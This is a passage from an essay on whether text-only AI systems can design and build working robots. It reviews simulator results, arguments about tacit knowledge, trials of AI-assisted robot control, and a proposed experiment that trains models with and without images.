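| Model | Learned from images? | Designs that ran properly | Designs that crossed flat ground |
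| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 100% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 67% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | No | 40% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | No | 33% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B | No | 0% | none to test |

Each model produced 15 designs, so Llama's 7% is a single robot. That robot is still a counterexample to the claim that a model trained only on text can't design a body that moves, at least in a simulator that someone else has written. The text-only models did worse overall, as we would expect if the insufficiency view were right. But they were also smaller or older than the best of the other models, and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's designs got across even though it was trained on images. We therefore can't conclude from the table that the lack of images was the reason they did worse.

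The robots that Chen and colleagues built were all GPT-5's, so Llama's one success never left the simulator.

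## From a design to a working machine

The finished design for the kitchen robot is a folder of files, but the robots that people build from those files will differ. One will have a tight wheel and another a loose wire, and somebody has to find and fix these faults before either robot can get up the ramp. Building a robot therefore takes physical work and knowledge of that particular robot, which didn't exist when the system wrote the files.

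### One robot, step by step

| Step | What text can already do | What depends on hands or eyes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Printing the chassis | Software cuts the CAD model into layers and writes the nozzle's path as printer code | Loading plastic, noticing a layer that has come loose, removing the part |
| Making the circuit board | Factories work from files that list the copper tracks and each component's position | Very little, if the factory does the soldering |
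| Fitting parts | Instructions can give the order and the screw sizes | Aligning, pushing, tightening a screw without stripping the plastic |
| Wiring | A list can match each wire to a terminal | Stripping wires, seating plugs, spotting a bad joint |
| Calibration | A program can calculate corrections from measurements | Running the robot and measuring where it goes |
| Fault-finding | A program can choose the next test and interpret the result | Holding the probes, noticing a smell or a wobble |

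Calibration is easier to direct by text than one might expect. Suppose the wheels are 12 centimetres apart and the left one turns 2% slower than the right. The robot then follows a circle with a radius of about 0.12 / 0.02, or 6 metres. After travelling a distance $d$ of 2 metres, it is off course by roughly

$$\frac{d^2}{2R} = \frac{2^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 0.33 \text{ m}$$

The person with the tape measure doesn't need to know any of this. They type "33 cm to the left", and the system calculates the 2% from that and speeds up the left motor. Electrical faults can be just as simple to find. If a voltmeter reads 6 volts where the wires leave the controller and nothing at the motor, there is a break in between.

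Fitting parts together takes more skill, but a good design can reduce how much. If a shaft has one flat side and the wheel has a matching D-shaped hole, the wheel can go on only one way. Similarly, in the 1970s engineers at the Draper Laboratory in Massachusetts built a springy wrist for factory robots that lets a slightly misaligned peg slide into a tight hole. The springs give way in the right direction, so the robot doesn't need a sense of touch to correct the alignment.

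### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that written instructions always leave something out. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in 1966, and he called the part people can't tell *tacit knowledge*. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall steers into the fall, and for a lean of angle $\theta$ at speed $v$ the curve that restores balance has a radius of about

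$$r = \frac{v^2}{g\tan\theta}$$

Cyclists balance without knowing the formula for it, and learning the formula doesn't help anyone ride. But a computer with a tilt sensor and a steering motor can use it, and engineers have built bicycles that balance themselves. Polanyi's example is therefore evidence about how people learn, and leaves open whether anyone can write the knowledge down for a machine.

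In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, invented in Canada. The laser needed a very short, even electrical discharge through the gas, and an ordinary spark would ruin it. The inventors had published articles about it and received visitors from all over the world. Even so, nobody Collins spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories succeeded after visits and phone calls to a laboratory that already had one, or after hiring somebody from such a laboratory.

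Contact with laboratories that had working lasers didn't always help, because they didn't fully understand the lasers either. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the metalwork had to be very precise. A British group found the shape impossible to make. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American group built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

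Decades later, Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) what had gone wrong with many of the copies. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which would make the lead to the top electrode too long. Visitors had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor up beside the electrode, so they built one too. A longer lead has more inductance, which resists sudden changes in current. The time a capacitor takes to discharge grows as $\sqrt{LC}$, where $L$ is the inductance and $C$ the capacitance, so if the lead accounts for most of the inductance, making it four times as long roughly doubles the discharge time. The slower discharge probably gave a spark time to form.

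The missing knowledge, that the lead must be kept short, fits in one sentence. Nobody had written it down because nobody knew that it mattered. In a 2010 book, Collins distinguished this sort of knowledge, which people could state but haven't, from bodily skill and from the knowledge people absorb by living in a society. The laser is good evidence that a library can lack essential knowledge, but not that symbols can't express it.

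Unlike those readers of journals, a purely symbolic system can ask questions. Some of the laser builders learned partly by telephone. One American group had an unusually detailed article, with scale drawings and part numbers, but still phoned its authors first to check the tolerances. After the call, the group decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. But Collins also found that scientists would answer a rival's questions truthfully and volunteer nothing else, knowing that the rival wouldn't think to ask about some important details. A helpful person can leave out the same details by accident, and a system that has never seen a workbench may not think to ask where the capacitor is.

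### Talking without doing

Collins then asked how much of a craft someone can learn through conversation. He called the result *interactional expertise*, meaning fluency in a specialism's language without the ability to practise it. A review in American Scientist describes Collins as the prototype, since he learned to discuss gravitational-wave physics like an expert but couldn't do the experiments or the mathematics. In a test reported in 2006, he and a physicist answered the same non-mathematical questions. Of nine specialists who compared the answers, seven couldn't tell who the physicist was and two thought it was Collins.

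Collins's most extreme example was Madeleine, described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth, had cerebral palsy and had never really used her hands. She had learned largely from people reading to her, and she spoke fluently and intelligently about the world. Collins accepts that a language depends on the bodies of the people who speak it, so a community without hands presumably wouldn't have a word for "grasp". But he thinks an individual can learn a community's language without sharing most of its members' physical abilities.

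The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had long argued that computers would need bodies to be intelligent, didn't accept the example. He pointed out that Madeleine had physical feelings and a body with an inside and an outside, which other people could move around in the world. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, also argued that Collins misunderstood embodiment and that his sociological perspective made the problem worse. Collins (2004) replied to them in *The trouble with Madeleine*. The dispute continued in *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), where Selinger granted that Collins's evidence about learning through language was valuable.

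Dreyfus's side argues that Madeleine's case tells us little about computers, because even her limited body gave her something a computer lacks. On this view, a system with no body shouldn't be able to talk properly about physical work, let alone do it. Collins also expected computers to fail, but mainly because they don't take part in the life and conversation of a society, rather than because they lack bodies.

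Text-only models have since become fluent without a body or a social life. This is awkward for both Collins and Dreyfus, but more so for Dreyfus, because Collins expected that talking would not require a body. Dreyfus's defenders can correctly say that the models' fluency comes from writers who had bodies, but what Madeleine learned from books also came from such writers.

When Sacks first put ordinary objects in Madeleine's hands, she couldn't recognise them, even though her sense of touch was basically normal. He asked the nurses to leave her food slightly out of reach, and one day she got hungry and impatient enough to grab a bagel. She began exploring objects by hand, and later became a sculptor. A lifetime of listening hadn't taught her to use her hands, but she learned quickly once she started practising. By analogy, a purely symbolic system might know enough to supervise someone fitting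 a wheel but be unable to fit one itself, even if it had hands.

### Instructing people

People can do the physical work, as they did for the 135 robots that Nehme and colleagues built. The best-documented trial of an AI helping people with an unfamiliar robot is Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025). Eight Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, formed two teams and spent a day trying to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet.

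On the tasks that both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. Online sources described many ways to do this, some of them wrongly, and the team without Claude believed a false claim and gave up on the easiest method. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

At one point the team with Claude told its robot to walk forward at 1 metre per second for five seconds. The other team's table was less than 5 metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot. The instruction was clear and the distance was easy to calculate, but nobody had checked whether the robot had enough room to walk that far.

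In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. The model finished four tasks in under 10 minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the team that had used Claude and 361 minutes for the other team. It still couldn't control the robot well enough to bring the ball back, although a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that could.

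These trials are useful evidence about connecting and programming a robot, which is part of getting the kitchen robot to work. They are much weaker evidence about assembly, because the robot came fully built. The first trial also had only one team in each condition, and the participants used Claude every day at work. Claude can interpret images, so we don't know how well a text-only model would have done.

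### Running machines and robots

Automated machines can replace some of the helpers. A system that can send files and pay invoices could order the chassis from a printing service and the finished circuit board from a factory. Factory robots can assemble such parts by repeating fixed movements, but engineers first have to set up clamps that hold every part in a known position, which is worthwhile for a large production run but not for a single robot. Nehme and colleagues estimate that assembling, repairing and testing their robots took 240 hours, or less than two hours each.

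For a single robot, a more flexible machine would be better, such as a robot arm that a language model can control. The simplest arrangement leaves the movements to other software. In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model trained only on text. A model like this could break a request to clean up a spill into steps such as getting a rag and going to the spill (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). Separate software with camera images estimated which steps were possible and carried them out. So a text-only model has already directed a physical robot, though with a great deal of help.

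Controlling the joints directly is much harder, partly because language models are slow. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 commands a second. The models tested could send one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the researchers paused the simulator while waiting for each command. Even then, direct control mostly failed. Several models did better when they wrote a program in advance, because the program could react to the robot's sensors at full speed. Some of these programs balanced a simulated four-legged robot for nearly two seconds.

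To test how much the models needed to see, the same study replaced camera images with detailed descriptions written by another model. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions because they were bad at reading exact positions from pictures, and newer ones did slightly worse. For a robot walking around, a compass reading in degrees helped every model in every setting tested, while most of the extra visual aids made little difference. A single number can evidently help more than another picture, as the measurement view would predict, but the models with the compass still had the camera.

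*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared methods on a real two-armed robot, using GPT-6 Astra. Each test had 20 arrangements of objects to pick up and put in containers.

| How GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot | One object, one container | Three objects, two containers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picked ready-made movements from text descriptions | 25% | not reported |
| Wrote a program that located objects and planned movements | 60% | 30% |
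| Looked at camera images and chose each movement | not reported | 90% |

The middle row is the most relevant to a purely symbolic system. The program used a camera, but its author didn't have to look through it, just as the kitchen robot's designer doesn't need a distance sensor. The program tended to fail on oddly shaped objects such as clamps, because its author would have had to anticipate them. Being able to see each object removed much of this problem. The text row doesn't isolate the effect of losing the pictures, because the model was also limited to a fixed set of movements, so the result is less damaging to the encoding view than it looks.

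The most demanding recent test is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026). It gave language models a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 test attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

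GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor belt had brought, which resembles a step in assembling a robot. The models did worse with soft or awkward objects. Together they got five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none of them loaded all the laundry into a washing machine. All of them could see through the robot's camera, but they could keep what they learned in practice only as text, so written notes and programs can evidently hold a useful part of a physical skill.

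Real robots are harder. The robotics company XDOF tested the same model on 16 tasks with two-armed robots, running each task 30 times, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The model succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It could tie a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done in this test.

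Specialised robot models learn from a different kind of data, which pairs images with robot actions. Google's RT-2, from 2023, started as a language model that could interpret images. Google then trained it on 130,000 demonstrations by robots, so that it could turn an image and an instruction into numbers for the position and rotation of the gripper. Google's Gemini Robotics 2.5 is a current model of this broad kind. By November 2026, general language models held the top two places in an index of robot-control tests, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), although most tasks on real robots remained unsolved. Until recently, training on robot actions had seemed to be the only way to get dexterous movement.

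How people train specialised models also matters for the argument about tacit knowledge. A roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* explains that someone steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and the model learns from the recordings. He had expected, much as Brooks would, that putting a key in a lock would require a sense of force, but a robot learned to do it from video alone. The people steering the robot probably couldn't have put into words exactly how they moved, but the model still learned their skill from a file of images and positions, all stored as numbers. A person had to perform the task before that file could exist.

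### Whether delegation counts as building

A purely symbolic system could direct nearly every step in building the kitchen robot. It could send files to the printer and the circuit-board factory, order the remaining parts, specify the assembly sequence, calculate the calibration and choose tests to find a fault. It would have to delegate fitting the parts together, soldering any loose wires, taking measurements and all visual inspection.

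Visual inspection may be the hardest task to delegate well, because the system depends on reports about whether each step worked. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) describes a test in which 13 AI models judged from images whether a robot had succeeded at a task. The best model scored 0.77 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5. A person would usually be more reliable about obvious failures, such as a wheel falling off, but a badly seated plug can look fine to anyone until the robot hits the bottom of the ramp.

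A system could build a robot by sending messages to a helper, in the sense that an engineer builds a bridge without pouring the concrete, though not in the narrow sense of doing the physical work itself. How much credit the system deserves depends on what the helper adds. A helper who pushes the wheel on when told to is only supplying manual labor. But if the helper sees that a wire will catch in the wheel and shortens it without mentioning it, the helper is doing part of the engineering, and the system's records would not show that it had needed the help.

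## An experiment that would settle the question

The evidence so far doesn't decide between the three views. One reason is that a helper can quietly shorten a wire. Another is that the agents behind the best robot designs had all learned from images. Even a text-only model has read a huge amount of engineering writing by people who could see and touch what they described, so when it picks a good gear ratio, it may have worked the ratio out or remembered someone else's. An experiment could separate these influences, although the full version would be expensive.

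### Earlier tests

Most earlier tests of physical competence for AGI were meant for systems with bodies. One condition in the Metaculus forecasting question *When will the first general AI system be devised* is that the system can assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, given suitable actuators and readable instructions. A single demonstration is enough to meet this condition. It would show that the system can turn written instructions into skilled movements, but the kit's makers have already ensured that the parts fit, and one success could be the best of fifty attempts. In the kitchen robot test, the system writes the instructions and a person follows them.

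*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel, Goertzel and colleagues, 2012) proposes seven scenarios. In one, the Wozniak test, named after the Apple co-founder, a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. It can ask the householder questions but can't have any physical help. A purely symbolic system would fail because it has no body, whether or not it could have designed the robot.

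In the preschool scenario, a system with a real or virtual body does tasks that include building a pyramid of blocks. It should learn faster from imitation, rewards and spoken instruction together than from imitation and rewards alone. Comparing the two measures how much words add to experience, but not how much a system can learn from words without it.

The school scenario comes closer. The system attends a real high-school class through a symbolic interface, and software, or hidden people if necessary, converts the scene and speech into symbols. A pass would show that a system can learn from textbooks. But the software or people converting the scene decide which objects are worth mentioning, and a robot builder often has to discover which objects matter.

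Adams and colleagues also advise drawing the test environment from a broad class instead of announcing a specific one in advance. A robot-building experiment should do the same.

### Training with and without images

The experiment first needs pairs of models that differ only in whether they were trained on images. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, trained such pairs at six sizes. Both models in a pair received the same text in the same order, but wherever one received an image, the other received a blank placeholder. All the models then answered spatial questions in words.

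Without images, the smallest model scored 15.1% and the largest scored 39.9%, a gain of nearly 25 points. With images, the largest model scored 44.3%, a further gain of about 4 points. Images helped most consistently with locating objects, following routes and planning how to stack blocks. They helped less consistently with physical common sense, which a robot builder also needs.

Pairs of already released models are less useful. In *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026), the image-trained Qwen3-VL-8B scored 42.1% on written spatial questions, and the text model it was built on scored 37.9%. But Qwen3-VL-8B had also received more training, which could explain part of the difference.

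The experiment would benefit from a third model, trained on drawings rewritten as CAD programs. *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) reports that models did better on scientific reasoning after learning from images of pages than after learning from text extracted from the same documents. A text-only model might therefore design badly because the extraction discarded the diagrams. If the third model designed as well as the image-trained one, the text-only model's problem would have been missing data that symbols could have supplied.

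### Designing, building and trying again

All three models would then go through the same trials, which adapt the RoboBuilder protocol:

1. Each model gets tasks and a kit of parts that people invented after its training ended, so it can't recall a published design.
2. It designs a robot with the same simulator and the same limit of 30 simulations. Only the image-trained model also sees pictures.
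3. It writes assembly instructions. A person who doesn't know what the machine is for follows them literally and adds no advice.
4. The robot attempts the real task. If it fails, separate copies of the model each get one form of feedback. One copy learns only that the robot failed, one gets numbers, and one gets the numbers and a video. Models without vision skip the video.
5. Each copy redesigns the robot, and people build and test the new version.

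The score is the share of all attempts that produce a working machine, including attempts that never get past the simulator. RoboBuilder's agents scored 57 out of 120 before any redesigns. It takes about 100 attempts per model to reliably tell a 60% success rate from a 40% one.

Step 4 compares redesigns made after the same failure with and without video, a comparison that RoboBuilder lacked. Instruments should collect the measurements, because a person who watched the robot and typed "the left wheel lifts" would have done part of the diagnosis by eye. The model could choose where to stick 20 small markers on the robot, and a tracking system could report their positions 50 times a second, producing 3,000 numbers a second. That is far less data than video, since uncompressed colour video at 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and 30 frames a second produces 90 million numbers a second. The model could also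 ask for bench measurements, such as the angle at which a tyre starts to slip.

Having the assembler follow the instructions literally would be stricter than what Nehme and colleagues did. Their median design took about 80 minutes to put together, and an analysis of it found 20 insertions that parts placed earlier would block. The builders presumably found ways around these. In the proposed experiment, the assembler would stop and type "step 14: the part does not fit", and the model would have to solve the problem.

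To detect unnoticed help from the assemblers, the researchers should plant harmless mistakes in the instructions, such as a wheel facing the wrong way. If the assemblers correct 3 out of 20 of these without saying so, they are probably correcting some of the model's mistakes too.

### Taking text away

The model without images might do well only by repeating what engineers had written. To test this, the researchers would train two more models without images. The training data for the first would exclude engineering text (manuals, mechanics textbooks, robotics forums and CAD files). The data for the second would also exclude every description of where physical things are, but keep pure mathematics. The researchers would also train a control model with the same amount of text removed at random, because having less training data could make any model worse.

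Researchers have already done this for other subjects. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When individual words and phrases were removed, an unfiltered model could match the largest filtered one on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents was much less effective, since an unfiltered model then needed about 1/30 of the computing. Models can learn a lot from small fragments of text. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages.

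Spatial description would be far harder to remove than medicine. Han and colleagues used a language model to label their training text, and it marked 13.5% of web segments and 27.9% of literature as describing spatial or part-whole relations. It marked only 2.4% of code, but that probably understates how much spatial information code contains. The program for the L-shaped bracket defines the shape exactly with almost no description in words. A filter would have to catch programs like that, along with captions and written descriptions of figures.

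The closest study of learning a skill without examples uses chess. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on games without any checks, then showed them positions with the king in check. Among the legal replies, the models ranked the move actually played highest in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models with normal training.

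The models without checks were worse than the normal models at telling legal replies from illegal ones. Marosi and Antal found pairs of positions in which the same two moves swapped roles, so that each escaped check on one board and left the king under attack on the other. The models without checks preferred the legal move on both boards in 65–78% of pairs, compared with 93–97% for the normal models. By analogy, a model that had read no engineering might choose sensibly among workable robot designs but fail to notice that some of its own designs can't work.

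Withheld knowledge can also come back quickly. Marosi and Antal removed 97% of the text about the programming language Rust from the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. When they restored the text, the model closed half the gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the data a normal model had needed to reach the same accuracy. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out text relevant to biological threats and found that their models could still use such information if it appeared in the prompt. So the robot trials would have to bar web searches, and the parts list could give dimensions but no engineering advice.

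The simulator is a harder leak to deal with, because people wrote the laws of mechanics into it. A model could learn those laws by running simulations, which is a legitimate way to get started but isn't the same as deducing them. Repeating some of the trials with bench tests and no simulator would show how much the model depended on the simulator.

### What researchers could do now

Capable text-only models still exist. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes a Chinese model with 753 billion parameters that accepts only text. SGLang's *Day-0 Model Support* (2026) lists Ling-3.1-flash, a large language model from October, without a multimodal label. But developers are increasingly adding vision. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 accepted only text, while its successor, K2.5, also accepts images (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*).

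DeepSeek has released a nearly matched pair of models, V4 Flash and a version with vision. According to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek debuts multimodal language model competitive with Opus 4.8*, the version with vision did better on six of seven text-based tests. As with the Qwen pair, extra training could explain some of the difference.

An inexpensive first step would be to rerun RoboBuilder with GLM-5.2, replacing every picture with numbers. RoboBuilder's original agents should also repeat their tasks without pictures, which would show how much pictures help during the work, though not how much they helped during training. If GLM-5.2 designed even a few robots that crossed real obstacles, and the assemblers added nothing to the designs, the strongest form of the insufficiency view would be hard to defend, though the model may have learned from text written by multimodal models. If GLM-5.2 failed,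 it might only be because it is weaker than the best multimodal models.

Training makes the full experiment expensive. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training. Han and colleagues needed 128 A100 chips for about 32 days, or about 98,000 chip-hours, to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. A model that small would probably fail every robot task with or without images, in which case we would learn nothing from the comparison.

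*GLM-5* describes a larger model that uses 40 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. The computing needed for training grows roughly with the product of those two numbers, so training at that scale would take about 163 times as much, or 16 million A100-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, each model would cost $32 million, and all six nearly $200 million. The models would also need the same extra training to act as agents.

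The workshop would cost much less. If each of the six models gets 100 attempts, and half the robots fail and go back for redesign, people would build about 1,250 robots. At RoboBuilder's rate of 1.8 hours per robot, that is a little over a year of work for one person.

Using smaller models might make the experiment cheaper. Marosi and Antal used models of up to 1 billion parameters to predict, fairly accurately, how much later a 7-billion-parameter model would learn a skill if it saw fewer examples of it. The same approach might work for written spatial questions, but it's much less certain that it would work for robots that climb ramps.

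### What each view predicts

| Condition | Insufficiency view | Encoding view | Measurement view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No images, all text kept | Far fewer working machines than with images | About as many | About as many, if both models get measurements |
| Drawings supplied as code | Little improvement | Most of any gap closes | Most of any gap closes |
| No feedback after a failure | Redesigns without images almost never work | Many work after more thought and simulation | Few work, with or without images |
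| Numbers only | Redesigns without images still rarely work | Slightly better than no feedback | Much better than no feedback |
| Video as well as numbers | Much better than numbers alone | About the same as numbers alone | About the same, if the numbers cover what went wrong |
| No engineering text | Almost nothing works | Progress is slower, but robots still work | Robots work after many more measurements |
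| No engineering text or spatial description | Nothing works | Robots work eventually, starting from mathematics | Robots work only after a great many measurements |
| Result that would count against the view | The model without images matches the image-trained one on unfamiliar tasks | The model without images stays far behind, even with drawings as code and numerical feedback | Numbers help no more than silence, or video reveals much that well-chosen numbers can't |

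The results would probably be mixed. For example, the model without images might do well on ramps and badly on ropes, which bend in ways that are hard to describe. That would support the insufficiency view only for some kinds of machine.

Spiegel considers images patchwork too, so he could expect both models to fail, and a tie at a low score wouldn't count against The Gradient's version of the insufficiency view. Testing it would require an additional model that had learned by controlling a body. If that model clearly beat the image-trained model at design, the result would be good evidence for Spiegel's claim.

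A working robot would show that a purely symbolic system can design one. If the robot failed, a different symbolic system might still succeed. It would be stronger evidence of a lasting limit if the gap between models with and without images kept growing with model size. In the spatial tests by Wu and colleagues, the gap did not grow steadily. It was 3.6 points at the second-smallest size, about 1.2 at two larger sizes and 4.4 at the largest.

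No result would resolve all of the disagreement. Harnad could still deny that the designer understands what a ramp is even if its robots climbed the ramp, and Chalmers could accept that the designer thinks even if they all failed. The experiment also could not settle whether a system that requests readings from a scale has a sense of weight, so the researchers would have to decide that before they started.
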